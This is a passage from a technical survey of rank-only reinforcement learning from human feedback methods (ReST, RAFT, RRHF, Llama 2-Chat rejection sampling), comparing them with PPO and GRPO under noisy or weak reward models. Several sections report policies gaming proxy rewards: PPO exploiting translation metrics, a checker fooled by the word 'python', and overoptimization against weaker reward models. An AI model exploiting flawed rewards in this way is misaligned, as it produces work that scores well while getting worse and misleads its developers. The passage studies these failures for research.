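ReST (reinforced self-training) is similar but depends on the scores themselves. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind introduced it for machine translation in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*. In a "Grow" step, the policy generates many translations of each source sentence. In an "Improve" step, the developer fine-tunes the policy on the translations that score above a threshold. Several Improve steps can reuse the same pool with rising thresholds, such as 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. This reduces the number of translations the policy has to generate, but each step trains on fewer examples than the last, so the group also lowered the learning rate.

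A monotone distortion of the scores can change which translations ReST keeps. Squaring the scores preserves their order, but a translation that scored 0.85 now scores 0.72 and falls below a threshold of 0.8. An offset that lowers the score of every translation of a sentence can have the same effect. If the best translation of a difficult sentence scores 0.65, ReST discards it, while RAFT still trains on it. Which method is better here depends on whether the translation is bad or the reward model scores every translation of that sentence too low.

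On a German-to-English benchmark, the supervised model's average reward was 70.9 on a scale from 0 to 100. ReST raised it to 77.8 after one Grow step and four Improve steps, and to 83.1 after a second Grow step and three more Improve steps. PPO reached 71.6 with a similar amount of data to one Grow step. The same reward model selected the training data and produced these scores, but human raters also judged ReST's translations better than the supervised model's. Gulcehre and colleagues found that PPO quickly exploited weaknesses in two other automatic translation metrics, raising the scores while the translations got worse.

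### The main RAFT experiment

Dong and colleagues compared RAFT with PPO on Meta's LLaMA-7B language model. They used HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which people chose the more helpful or harmless of two replies. They fine-tuned the model on the preferred replies, then trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model, which scored the preferred reply higher in about 75 percent of validation pairs. They then used each method to optimize the fine-tuned model against the reward model.

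The table shows results on 4,608 test prompts. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts held-out replies that people preferred, so lower is better. Temperature controls how varied the samples are, and the RAFT runs here used a temperature of 1.0.

| Model | Reward | Perplexity | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 0.772 | 3.781 | 145.4 |
| PPO, KL coefficient 0.1 | 2.077 | 4.156 | 127.8 |
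| PPO, KL coefficient 0.05 | 2.16 | 4.469 | 125.0 |
| RAFT, K = 8 | 2.143 | 3.921 | 146.1 |
| RAFT, K = 32 | 2.294 | 4.031 | 156.2 |

RAFT with K = 32 reached the highest reward, with lower perplexity than either PPO run. Its reward also exceeded the 1.873 average for the replies that people had preferred in the dataset. With K = 8, RAFT earned about the same reward as PPO with the weaker penalty. In this experiment, RAFT raised the proxy reward as far as PPO did, even though it ignored the size of the scores.

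The comparison between RAFT and PPO was not entirely even. Because of memory limits, the researchers trained PPO with low-rank adaptation, which updates a small set of added parameters, while RAFT updated the whole model. They also tried several values of K and sampling temperatures for RAFT but left PPO's sampling settings at their defaults, though they did tune PPO's learning rate and KL penalty. RAFT took 5 to 7 hours, and the fastest PPO run took 8.7 hours on the same machine.

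The table reports the proxy reward, so the judgments of people and GPT-4 are better evidence of quality. Seven people compared responses to 100 random test prompts without knowing which model had written each response. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time.

| RAFT with K = 32 against | Human: win, lose, tie | GPT-4: win, lose, tie |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, KL coefficient 0.1 | 66, 14, 20 | 65, 32, 3 |
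| PPO, KL coefficient 0.05 | 44, 32, 24 | 69, 28, 3 |
| RAFT, K = 8 | 40, 24, 36 | 48, 37, 15 |

The first result is clear, but a human split of 44 to 32 could easily be chance. RAFT's longer answers may also have helped it, even though GPT-4 was instructed to ignore length. On these prompts, at least, the higher proxy reward did not come with visibly worse answers.

Raising K brought diminishing returns. At a temperature of 0.85, the final reward was 2.180 with 8 samples, 2.251 with 16 and 2.329 with 32, all with the same perplexity. Dong and colleagues show that, for rewards with a fixed upper limit, the advantage of best-of-K over a single sample grows no faster than the square root of log K. They therefore repeat the selection over several rounds instead of using one very large K.

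Temperature had a smaller effect on reward. With K = 8, raising it from 0.7 to 1.0 lowered the final reward from 2.198 to 2.143 but made the trained model's answers more varied. At 0.7, the reward was also much lower on test prompts than on training prompts, which suggests that training on less varied samples made the policy generalize poorly.

Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.1 lowered RAFT's final reward from 2.143 to 2.029. The penalty kept the policy closer to the initial model but barely changed perplexity or diversity. In PPO, a stronger penalty did lower perplexity.

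### How rounds compound

RAFT's rounds build on each other, so a small K can in principle amount to very strong selection. Let u be a response's score quantile under the original policy. The best of K samples falls at or below u only if all K do, which has probability u^K. If fine-tuning reproduces this distribution exactly, the next round draws K samples from it, and the best of those falls at or below u with probability

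(u^K)^K = u^(K²).

After T rounds, the probability is u^(K^T), the same as for best-of-K^T sampling from the original policy. Similarly, in a knockout tournament, the best of eight group winners is the best of all the entrants in those eight groups.

The table shows this for K = 8. The last column uses the earlier invented reward model, which gives an enormous, meaningless score to one response in 1,000.

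| Rounds | Equivalent selection | KL (nats) | Chance that a faulty response wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best of 8 | 1.20 | 0.8% |
| 2 | Best of 64 | 3.17 | 6.2% |
| 3 | Best of 512 | 5.24 | 40% |
| 4 | Best of 4,096 | 7.32 | 98% |

Three rounds of best-of-8 take only 24 samples per prompt, compared with 512 for direct selection. But one round can make an answer at most 8 times more common, while three rounds can make it up to 512 times more common. A developer who chose K = 8 because best-of-8 was known to be safe could not assume the same of the model after the third round. Top-fraction filtering compounds in the same way. If the model fits the kept responses exactly after each round, keeping the top eighth three times leaves the top 1/512 of the original responses.

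*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) builds repeated selection into the training objective. It fine-tunes the policy to match the whole best-of-n distribution of an anchor, a reference model that is updated as the policy improves. According to *Faster WIND* (2024), the anchor can be an exponential moving average of the policy, which gives recent versions more weight. As the anchor improves, the same n amounts to more selection relative to the original model.

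In practice, RAFT training moves the policy much less than this arithmetic implies. With K = 8, Dong and colleagues needed 15 to 18 rounds before the reward levelled off. Fifteen exact rounds would equal best-of-35-trillion sampling, about 30 nats from the initial model. But the whole run raised the reward less than one exact round would have. The responses selected from the initial model in the first round, sampled at temperature 1.0, averaged a reward of 2.48, while the finished policy averaged 2.143. With K = 32, the two figures were 3.43 and 2.294. The shortfall is probably larger than these figures show, because the group tested the finished policies at temperature 0.7, and lower temperatures raised the first-round scores.

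One reason is that fine-tuning cannot copy the selection rule from so few examples. In each round, the policy trains twice on one winning response to each of 2,048 prompts, and then has to answer different prompts. It can learn what the winners have in common, such as a helpful tone or more detail, but not the lucky choice of words that put one response ahead of seven others. Later rounds also have less variation to select from if the policy's responses have become more alike.

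The KL can be large even when the gain in reward is small, because fine-tuning also teaches the policy incidental features of the selected text. Dong and colleagues trained with four KL penalty strengths and found that stronger penalties kept the KL lower. The reward levelled off during training. With exact fitting and no penalty, it would have kept rising until the policy gave only its highest-scored response to each prompt, and the KL would have risen by about 2 nats per round. The group also observed that supervised fine-tuning changes the model considerably in the early rounds, so PPO may be better when a developer wants only a slight change.

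### Rejection sampling in Llama 2-Chat

Meta used this kind of training on a much larger scale for Llama 2-Chat, a family of chat models with up to 70 billion parameters that it released in July 2023. The team trained five successive versions with human feedback and used only rejection sampling up to the fourth. For each new version, they sampled K answers per prompt from the most recent model, scored them with their best reward model at the time, and fine-tuned on the highest-scored answer. Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated answers, and the smaller models trained on the highest-scored ones.

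Dong and colleagues had tested a similar form of distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output. GPT-Neo-2.7B started at a reward of −1.23. It reached 0.210 when trained on the best of its own responses and 0.739 when trained on the best of LLaMA-7B's.

At first, each version of Llama 2-Chat learned only from samples of the version before it. Overall performance kept improving, but some abilities got worse. The third version, for example, had more trouble than earlier ones writing rhyming lines in poems. Repeated selection can plausibly cause this even when the reward model ranks answers correctly. If few prompts ask for poetry, few of the selected answers contain any, so little in the new training data preserves the skill. Meta then added the best samples from all earlier versions to the training set. It reported that this considerably improved performance and solved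 the problem, but gave no figures. In ReST, Gulcehre and colleagues similarly kept the original human translations in the training data to stop the policy from drifting too far.

Meta also kept updating the reward model. Annotators compared new answers every week, and the team gathered samples from the latest model before each new round to keep the reward model accurate on the policy's current answers. Meta eventually collected more than a million comparisons of its own. This process addresses errors that ranking cannot remove, because when the policy starts to produce a new kind of bad answer that the reward model scores highly, annotators can see it and mark it as worse. Meta compared the reward model's scores with those of a second reward model trained on varied public data and found no sign that the two were diverging. The team suggested that the repeated updates may have helped, but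 did not test this separately.

For the final version, the team first applied rejection sampling, then trained the resulting model further with PPO. They described rejection sampling as the broader search because it compares many answers to one prompt, and PPO as the deeper one because each update changes the policy that produces the next answers. Unlike rejection sampling, PPO depends on the size of the scores, so the team rescaled them to keep training stable and to balance them against a KL penalty.

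### Selection with more than one score

By 2025, selecting a model's best responses and training on them had become a standard component of other methods. *BRiTE* (2025) cites nine examples from 2021 to 2024 and connects them to an older statistical method, rejection-sampling expectation-maximization, which alternates between drawing samples that meet a condition and fitting the model to them.

Some newer methods keep the selection step but replace the fine-tuning. In *MINT*, Tu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) train a model for emotional-support conversations. They sample eight candidate replies per turn, and a fixed language model scores each for practical progress and emotional quality. They rank each reply by the lower of its two scores, so a warm but useless reply ranks low. They then use direct preference optimization (DPO) to raise the probability of the top reply relative to the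 bottom one.

On 406 held-out turns, the average of the lower of the two scores was 0.37 after supervised training and rose to 0.64. However, the same language model selected the training pairs and graded the results, so the gain is in proxy reward. The selection is also sensitive to miscalibration, even though it ends in a ranking. If the judge is stricter about progress than about emotional quality, progress will more often be the lower score and will decide more of the rankings. A monotone distortion of only one score can therefore change which reply wins.

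### Right-or-wrong rewards

Much recent work on reasoning replaces the reward model with a program that checks the final answer. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) simplified ReST in this way for maths and programming, using a binary reward, so selecting the best responses means keeping the correct ones.

Most of the difference between rank-only and score-based methods disappears when rewards take only two values. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, samples a group of responses to a prompt and weights each by how many standard deviations its score is from the group's average. If one answer in four is correct, it gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58, whether the two possible scores are 0 and 1 or −1 and 100. Keeping only correct answers relies slightly more on information beyond the ranking. If all four answers are right, the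 developer keeps them, and if all four are wrong, the developer discards them, even though the ranking is a tie in both cases.

The effect of repeated rounds also depends on whether a correctness check or a learned reward model scores the answers. Suppose a policy answers a question correctly a quarter of the time. Fitting it exactly to its correct answers would make it always correct, at a KL divergence of log 4, or 1.39 nats, from the original policy. A second round would change nothing, because all the answers would tie. A learned reward model nearly always gives answers different scores, even if the differences are only noise, so later rounds can keep changing the policy.

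Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), who included several of RAFT's original developers, tested RAFT in this setting in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*. They used about 860,000 maths problems and sampled four answers to each prompt in a batch. They also introduced RAFT++, which corrects for changes in the policy between generating an answer and training on it. It weights each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one and limits, or clips, that ratio to avoid very large updates. The table shows average accuracy on three maths benchmarks.

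| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++ came within a point of GRPO on both models without training on any wrong answers. Clipping was essential, since RAFT with probability ratios but no clipping did worse than plain RAFT.

RAFT++ and GRPO reached similar results. RAFT++ improved faster at first, but it slowed at around 100 iterations and GRPO overtook it. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and a policy with low entropy keeps giving much the same answers. Entropy fell much faster in RAFT++ than in GRPO, and progress slowed once it had settled at a low level. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the RAFT++ policy was exploring too few lines of reasoning to find better ones.

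They do not establish exactly why training only on correct answers has this effect, but a plausible mechanism is that raising the probability of one correct solution takes probability from everything else, including correct solutions that were not among the four samples. Those solutions are then less likely to appear in the next round, so chance differences in early samples can grow over later rounds. Lowering the probability of wrong answers frees some probability for solutions that the policy has not yet sampled.

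Allowing larger increases in token probability reduced the problem. Xiong and colleagues raised the upper clipping limit from 20 to 28 percent above the old probability and left the lower limit at 20 percent below it. On LLaMA-3.2-3B, the change kept entropy more stable, and the modified RAFT++ outperformed the original later in training.

Training on wrong answers did not always help, however. The group tested Reinforce, a basic policy-gradient method that raises the probability of every correct answer and lowers that of every wrong one. It scored 24.2 percent on LLaMA-3.2-3B, less than plain RAFT. The biggest improvement came from dropping prompts on which all four answers were wrong, where Reinforce can only push answers down. GRPO ignores these prompts because every answer's reward equals the average, which gives each answer a weight of zero. Once the group had removed them, along with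 prompts on which every answer was correct, dividing by the standard deviation added little. Without that division, the filtered method scored 28.5 percent on LLaMA-3.2-3B and 56.4 percent on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, level with GRPO on both.

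## RAFT and PPO trained against noisy and weak reward models

In all these RAFT experiments, the developers took the reward model as given. In an appendix, Dong and colleagues also examined what happens when its scores are wrong, using two small experiments that they described as an initial study. They expected RAFT to cope better than PPO because RAFT uses only the order of the scores.

### Calibration of the reward model

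They began by checking the 3-billion-parameter reward model from their main experiment against people's actual choices. The gap between two responses' scores implies a probability that people will prefer the higher-scoring one. When the model strongly favored one response, people chose it less often than predicted and chose the other more often, so the score gaps were too large. For example, if responses with a predicted 90 percent chance of winning actually won 80 percent of the time, a gap of 2.2 should have been 1.4.

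Dong and colleagues suggested that this error would harm PPO more than RAFT, but they did not test this because they thought a proper test would need more extensive experiments. The error does not affect RAFT, which selects the same responses when the gaps are too large as long as their order is right. The harm to PPO is unknown and may be small. If every gap is too large by the same factor, the effect is the same as that of a weaker KL penalty, and the developers had already tried penalty coefficients over a tenfold range. If the factor varies, the error would be harder to correct by tuning the coefficient. The calibration check also covered only responses from the dataset, and calibration could be worse on the responses a policy writes later in training.

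### Random noise

The experiment they did run used random noise. They trained RAFT with K = 32 and PPO on the same reward model, and added noise to its scores in one of three ways:

1. Every score gets its own normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1.
2. With probability 0.2, a prompt gets an offset of −0.75, −0.25, 0.5 or 1, which all its responses share, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1.
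3. With probability 0.2, a single response gets its own offset from the same four values, plus the same noise.

The offsets imitate a reward system that uses a classifier to choose among several reward models, such as one for helpfulness and one for safety. The classifier may misclassify a whole prompt or a single response.

The training curves show the reward with the noise removed. Under noise, PPO learned much more slowly and reached a lower reward. With the offsets, it also converged to a different policy. RAFT's curves stayed closer to its noise-free run, and RAFT did well when the offset depended only on the prompt.

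Adding noise separately to each of a prompt's scores can change their ranking, while a shared offset cannot. If the noise on each score has a standard deviation of 1, two responses that are 1 point apart swap places 24 percent of the time, and two that are 3 points apart swap 2 percent of the time. A real classifier error would probably do more damage than the shared offset suggests, because the classifier could send a harmless question to the safety model, which may well rank the answers in a different order.

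The noise was also too weak to affect RAFT much. If the scores for each prompt are roughly normally distributed, the first-round averages of 2.48 for the best of 8 and 3.43 for the best of 32 imply a standard deviation of about 1.5 within a prompt. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 then reduces the gain from selection by 17 percent, so the winners would average about 2.9 instead of 3.4. This is equivalent to lowering K from 32 to about 14, and in the group's tests at a temperature of 0.85, lowering K from 32 to 16 reduced the final reward by only 0.08 points. The noise with offsets was weaker still. When each response has its own offset, the overall standard deviation of the noise is 0.54, because four responses in five get none. Dong and colleagues explain RAFT's stability similarly. They say that noise sometimes puts a second-best response into the training set, but the set is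 still far better than the current policy's average output. The same noise would matter more later in training if the policy's responses became more alike.

### Differences between the RAFT and PPO runs

PPO's poor result is harder to explain. The noise did not depend on a response's content, so on average it added the same amount to every response to a prompt, which leaves the best policy under PPO's objective unchanged. Noise makes each update less accurate, but these errors average out with enough samples. PPO's lower final reward therefore probably reflects how the group trained it more than any change in which responses scored higher on average.

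One likely cause is that the group skipped the usual step of subtracting 4.82 from every score. Without it, the supervised model starts at a reward of about 5.6 instead of 0.8, and nearly every response scores above the PPO critic's prediction until the critic learns to predict rewards of that size. The noise-free PPO run also skipped this step, but the omission may have made PPO more sensitive to noise.

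RAFT also compared 32 responses to each prompt and drew about 65,000 per round, while PPO drew one response per prompt and 2,048 per update. PPO used low-rank adaptation, as it had in the main experiment. Any of these differences could produce a gap in robustness even between two methods that both used the size of the scores.

*Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models* (2024) comes closer to separating the causes, because it keeps PPO and changes which samples it trains on. The method ranks the sampled responses and uses those with high or low scores more often, on the grounds that reward models are least reliable for scores in the middle. It outperformed ordinary PPO across a range of tasks. PPO still used the size of the scores, so careful selection can help even when ranks don't replace scores in training.

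Other comparisons of PPO with this kind of fine-tuning have produced very different results, which also suggests that the details of training matter a lot. Xiong and colleagues found that the two methods performed almost equally well on maths with the larger of their models. In *Echo Chamber* (2025), a 150-million-parameter model reached 60 percent on GSM8K with PPO but stayed below 45 percent after three rounds of fine-tuning on its own correct answers. Each round restarted from the original model, which may have limited the improvement.

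### Noise with equal numbers of samples

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) compared RAFT with REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), a score-based method that uses the same number of samples, in *Back to Basics*. RLOO draws k responses to a prompt and weights each one by how far its score is above or below the average of the others. They trained Pythia-6.9B on summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR) and on HH-RLHF, and Llama-7B on HH-RLHF only. GPT-4 then compared the models' outputs with reference texts. The table shows win rates in percent.

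| Method | TL;DR, Pythia | HH-RLHF, Pythia | HH-RLHF, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, k = 4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RAFT, k = 4 | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| RLOO, k = 2 | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RAFT, k = 2 | 72.1 | 37.7 | 58.4 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

In every column, RAFT beat PPO but lost to RLOO at the same k. PPO may have been a weak baseline, since its Llama model's answers averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 62.4 for RAFT with k = 4.

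Ahmadian and colleagues then added normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, 3 or 5 to every score. At 3 and 5, RAFT lost far more reward than RLOO. One would expect the opposite if ignoring the size of the scores protected a method from noise.

The case of two responses shows why. RLOO raises the probability of the higher-scored response and lowers that of the other, both in proportion to the score gap. Suppose the true gap is 1 and each score has noise with a standard deviation of 3. The measured gap is often wrong, but it still averages 1, so the errors cancel over many prompts. RAFT trains on the higher-scored response, which is the better one only 59 percent of the time, and gives it the same weight whether or not it is better.

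The two noise experiments are compatible. RAFT held up well against noise with a standard deviation of 1 in the first, and the large losses in the second appeared only at 3 and 5. Those levels are extreme, because the rewards of the trained Llama models' answers had a standard deviation of about 1.8. RAFT also chose from 32 responses in the first experiment, but from only two or four in the second, by Ahmadian and colleagues. Their comparison of RAFT with RLOO does not isolate the effect of ranking either, because RLOO learns from every response and RAFT only from the highest-ranked one. They attribute RAFT's fragility partly to the samples it discards.

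A strong KL penalty hurt RAFT in a similar way. With k = 2 and a coefficient of 0.1, RAFT and RLOO moved equally far from the reference policy, but RLOO earned more reward. With coefficients of 0.25 and above, RAFT earned less reward than RLOO and moved further from the reference policy, even though the penalty is meant to limit that movement. This is probably because a large penalty can change which response RAFT ranks first.

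### Errors that a policy can exploit

Adding noise to rewards does not reproduce the errors that cause most of the damage in practice, because a policy cannot learn which responses will receive favorable noise. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on errors in automatic checkers, concludes that random errors mostly slow learning. Wrong approvals that a policy can learn to trigger may stall training or make it collapse, sometimes even when they are rare at first. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues covered in the survey, a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" cut a model's accuracy on arithmetic tasks from 85.6 to 0.6 percent. Such right-or-wrong rewards contain almost no information beyond rank, so a rank-only method would have had no advantage there.

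Dong and colleagues' other experiment did include errors of this sort. They used their 3-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward and trained two weaker reward models as proxies, one based on the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and one on the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo. They ran RAFT with K = 16 and PPO against each proxy and recorded the gold reward during training.

Both methods overoptimized. With the GPT-2 proxy, RAFT reached much higher peaks than PPO in both proxy and gold reward, but its gold reward then fell considerably. With the GPT-Neo proxy, RAFT's peaks were only slightly higher, and the decline was much smaller. For both methods, the gold reward usually began to fall when the proxy reward levelled off or rose more slowly, so the group recommends stopping training at that point.

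These results do not show that RAFT resists overoptimization better than PPO. RAFT's higher peak is useful to a developer who stops training in time, but RAFT also pushed the proxy reward higher, so its later fall may simply reflect more optimization. Testing resistance separately from the amount of optimization would require comparing gold reward at equal proxy reward, as in the 2022 experiments. PPO's KL penalty and smaller set of trainable parameters may also have limited how far it optimized the proxy reward.

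The gold reward model was also fairly weak. It agreed with people on only about 75 percent of pairs, and it was apparently trained on the same human comparisons as the proxies. In the 2022 experiments, by contrast, the gold model produced the labels, so it was correct by definition. If all three reward models shared a bias, such as a preference for long answers, exploiting it would have raised the gold reward too. By human judgment, overoptimization could therefore have started earlier than the curves suggest.

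In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) measured how ordering errors become more common during training. They labelled public datasets with an 11-billion-parameter gold model and trained a 770-million-parameter proxy to predict the gold model's choices. They then tested the proxy on pairs of responses that a policy generated at successive stages of training. The proxy's accuracy fell as the policy moved away from the original data. Any method that trains on the responses the proxy scores highest, whether or not it uses the size of the scores, therefore learns from a less reliable ranking as training continues.

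The same group also tested a method close to RAFT with K = 2, which fine-tunes on the better of two responses. On two of three tasks, drawing the pairs from the current policy gave a higher gold win rate at a given KL than using a fixed dataset. On the third, a set of chatbot conversations, the fixed dataset did about as well. When they saved the pairs a policy generated during training and trained a fresh copy on them in random order, the copy did about as well as the original method. The benefit of fresh samples therefore seems to have come from the responses themselves, not from the order in which the policy saw them.

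### Correcting the ranking

An ordering error can spread quickly, as it did in the early RAFT run that filled its answers with emoji and # signs. If one response in 1,000 contained an emoji and always ranked first, exact fitting with K = 32 would raise the share of such responses to 64 percent in two rounds. Cleaning or deleting the affected samples worked because it changed the ranking, removing those responses from first place before the policy could learn from them. But this required a defect that a simple filter could find, and no such filter exists for confident wrong answers.

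Another approach is to correct the reward model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) uses adversarial training to make the reward model score more cautiously, then uses those scores for rejection sampling. On the film-review dataset IMDB, rejection sampling with the original reward model had a win rate against human responses of 28.4 percent with 16 samples and 34.2 percent with 128. With the pessimistic reward model, the win rate was between 36.6 and 39.2 percent at every sample size. The selection rule was the same, so the improvement came from a better ranking.

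Errors can also come from the reward model's training labels. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on comparisons after randomly reversing 30 percent of them, then used it for PPO. The gold reward, which came from an OpenAssistant model, fell late in training but kept improving when the labels were clean. The final policy had a win rate of 48.7 percent with the noisy labels and 74.3 percent with the clean ones.

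Reversed labels shrink the gaps between a reward model's scores and put more pairs in the wrong order, and using only rankings helps with just the first problem. If people prefer A to B 90 percent of the time, the corrupted data will show 66 percent. With unlimited data, the reward model would mostly learn smaller gaps in the right order, which would do little harm to a rank-only method. With limited data, the weaker signal also leads the reward model to order more pairs wrongly, and these errors stay the same during policy training, so a policy can learn to exploit them. Smaller gaps alone should have kept PPO closer to the reference policy, because the KL penalty would have outweighed them more easily. But the policy trained with corrupted labels moved further away than the one trained with uncorrupted labels, so wrong orderings are the likelier cause of its decline. RAFT would have trained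 on those wrong orderings too, although the experiment included only PPO.

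## RRHF: a pairwise ranking loss over several responses

RAFT trains on the best of K responses and discards the others, even though the reward model has ranked them all. RRHF (Rank Responses to align Human Feedback) also learns from the order of the others. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues at Alibaba introduced it in April 2023, the same month as RAFT. It trains the policy to assign higher probabilities to responses that the reward model scores higher.

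### The source of the loss in summarization

The idea comes from work on summarizing news articles. A summarization model usually learns to reproduce one reference summary per article, so it isn't trained to rank imperfect summaries. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022) found in *BRIO* that BART, a standard model, assigned the higher probability to the better of two candidate summaries only 54.8 percent of the time. The better summary was the one with the higher ROUGE score, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with the reference.

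"BRIO: Bringing Order to Abstractive Summarization" had BART write several summaries of each article and ranked them by ROUGE. It added a loss for every pair in which the better summary's probability per token did not exceed the other's by a set margin. The margin was larger for summaries further apart in the ranking. After training, the model ordered 79.6 percent of pairs correctly, and its own summaries improved from 44.3 to 47.8 on one version of ROUGE.

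Liu and colleagues kept the ordinary loss on the reference summary alongside the ranking loss. A model trained on the ranking loss alone lost the ability to write summaries, though it could still judge them. They got the best results when the ranking loss had 100 times the weight of the ordinary one.

The model showed little sign of having merely learned to exploit ROUGE. Its score on BERTScore, a separate measure that compares meaning, rose from 27.4 to 32.1, close to the 32.6 it reached when BERTScore supplied the ranking. Some reference summaries also contained "click here", left over from a web page, and BART copied the phrase into 96 of its test summaries. The retrained model never used it, probably because candidates containing it seldom ranked high.

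### The RRHF loss

RRHF replaces ROUGE with a reward model. For a prompt x, a developer collects k responses y_1 to y_k and the reward model gives them scores r_1 to r_k. The policy π then gives each response a score of its own, the average log probability of its tokens:

p_i = (1/|y_i|) × Σ_t log π(y_i,t | x, y_i,<t),

where |y_i| is the number of tokens in the response, y_i,t is its t-th token and y_i,<t stands for the tokens before that one. The ranking loss adds up the disagreements between the two sets of scores:

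L_rank = Σ max(0, p_i − p_j), over all pairs with r_i < r_j.

A pair adds to the loss only if the policy prefers the response that the reward model ranks lower. The full loss also includes the SFT loss on the response with the highest reward score, y_best:

L = L_rank − Σ_t log π(y_best,t | x, y_best,<t).

RRHF is rank-only because it uses the reward scores only to decide which response in each pair should come first and which response is the best.

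Yuan and colleagues simplified the loss they adapted from *BRIO*. They dropped the margins, which take time to tune, and gave both parts of the loss equal weight. In preliminary tests, giving the ranking loss 10 or 100 times the weight made the results worse.

The SFT loss directly raises the probability of the top response, which the ranking loss alone does not guarantee. The ranking loss depends only on differences between the policy's scores, so it does not change if every response in the group becomes less likely by the same amount per token. According to *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024), losses of this kind can make the probabilities of good and bad responses rise or fall together, so even an ideal response can become less likely.

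### An example with four responses

The four answers about leap years show how training proceeds. The reward model correctly ranks them A, B, C, D, with the long, wrong answer last. The lengths and probabilities in the table are invented.

| Response | Tokens | Total log probability | p at the start | p later in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | −48 | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| B | 30 | −27 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
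| C | 35 | −35 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| D | 400 | −320 | −0.8 | −1.1 |

At the start, the policy scores D highest and A lowest, and five of the six pairs are in the wrong order. A trails B by 0.3, C by 0.2 and D by 0.4, while B trails D by 0.1 and C trails D by 0.2. The ranking loss is the sum of these gaps, 1.2. The sixth pair, B and C, is in the right order and adds nothing to the loss.

Every misordered pair pushes its better response up and its worse response down, with the same force however large the gap. A is the better response in three such pairs and D is the worse one in three, so the loss pushes A up and D down strongly. B and C are each the better response once and the worse response once, so the pushes on them cancel. As A rises and D falls, the pairs come into order one by one and drop out of the loss. In the last column, all six pairs are in order and the ranking loss is zero, although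 neighboring responses are only 0.1 apart. After that, only the SFT loss on A trains the policy, unless a pair becomes misordered again.

This stopping rule distinguishes RRHF from a loss built on the Bradley-Terry formula, which keeps widening the gap between two responses after their order is right. It also means the policy's probabilities need not reflect how much better one response is than another.

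Errors in the reward model's ranking carry over into the training signal. If random noise swaps B and C, one pair in six pushes the policy the wrong way, whereas fine-tuning on the best response alone would be unaffected. A bias toward length, which puts D first, does more harm. The policy already gives D the highest p, so no pair involving D adds to the ranking loss, and the SFT loss trains the policy to write D. The total ranking loss is then 0.5, lower than with the correct ranking, because the policy and the reward model both wrongly put D first.

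### The effect of dividing by length

Each additional token lowers a response's total log probability, so a long response nearly always has a lower total than a short one. D's total of −320 is far below the others, so a ranking loss based on totals would be zero for every pair that includes D. If a 400-token response should rank first, the policy would have to close a gap of hundreds of nats. Averaging the log probability over tokens puts all four responses on the same scale. On that scale, D's wording is more likely than A's under the policy, with a typical token probability of 45 percent compared with 30 percent.

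Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, explain why methods like RRHF need to divide by response length more than others do. DPO compares each response's probability with its probability under a reference model, which cancels much of the effect of length. Neither RRHF nor SimPO, the method they analyze, has a reference model in its loss, and without the division SimPO is prone to exploiting length severely.

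Dividing by length corrects the policy's scores and not the reward model's. If the reward model overvalues long answers, they still rank too high.

### Results on helpful and harmless dialogue

Yuan and colleagues tested RRHF on HH-RLHF, the dataset from the main RAFT experiment. They trained three 7-billion-parameter models: LLaMA; Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that follows instructions; and Alpaca-sft, which is Alpaca fine-tuned on the dataset's preferred replies. For each prompt, they had the starting model write four responses and added the preferred and rejected replies from the dataset, which gave six responses and 15 pairs.

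RRHF sampled and scored all the responses before training, so only the policy had to be in memory during training. Sampling and training each took 4 to 6 hours on eight GPUs. However, each prompt needed more memory than under PPO because the policy processed several responses at once.

The table shows average reward on test prompts. For RRHF, the group generated the four responses with diverse beam search, which looks for high-probability responses that differ from one another.

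| Starting model | Before training | PPO | RRHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | −1.89 | −1.62 | −1.34 |
| Alpaca | −1.18 | −1.03 | −1.03 |
| Alpaca-sft | −1.46 | −1.25 | −1.19 |

RRHF matched PPO on Alpaca and beat it on the other two. With top-p sampling, which draws tokens at random, RRHF reached −0.96 on Alpaca, about the same as picking the best of four Alpaca responses at run time (−0.97). Three runs of the diverse-beam version ranged from −1.05 to −1.01, so the improvement from top-p sampling is only slightly larger than the variation between those runs.

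These test scores are proxy rewards, because they come from the same reward model that ranked the training responses. People compared 100 pairs of responses from the Alpaca models trained with RRHF and with PPO. RRHF won 27, tied 48 and lost 25, which is not a detectable difference. It did much better against the dataset's preferred replies, with 59 wins, 30 ties and 11 losses. The annotators gave the same verdict on only 57.7 percent of the pairs that several of them judged, though they rarely contradicted each other outright.

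The lower-ranked responses did contribute. In a version of the experiment that used ordinary beam search, removing the ranking loss lowered Alpaca's reward from −1.03 to −1.14. Without that loss, the method just fine-tunes on the best of six responses, which is essentially one round of RAFT, and it improved on the original Alpaca by only 0.04. So the ranking loss accounted for nearly three quarters of the gain, at least as measured by the reward model.

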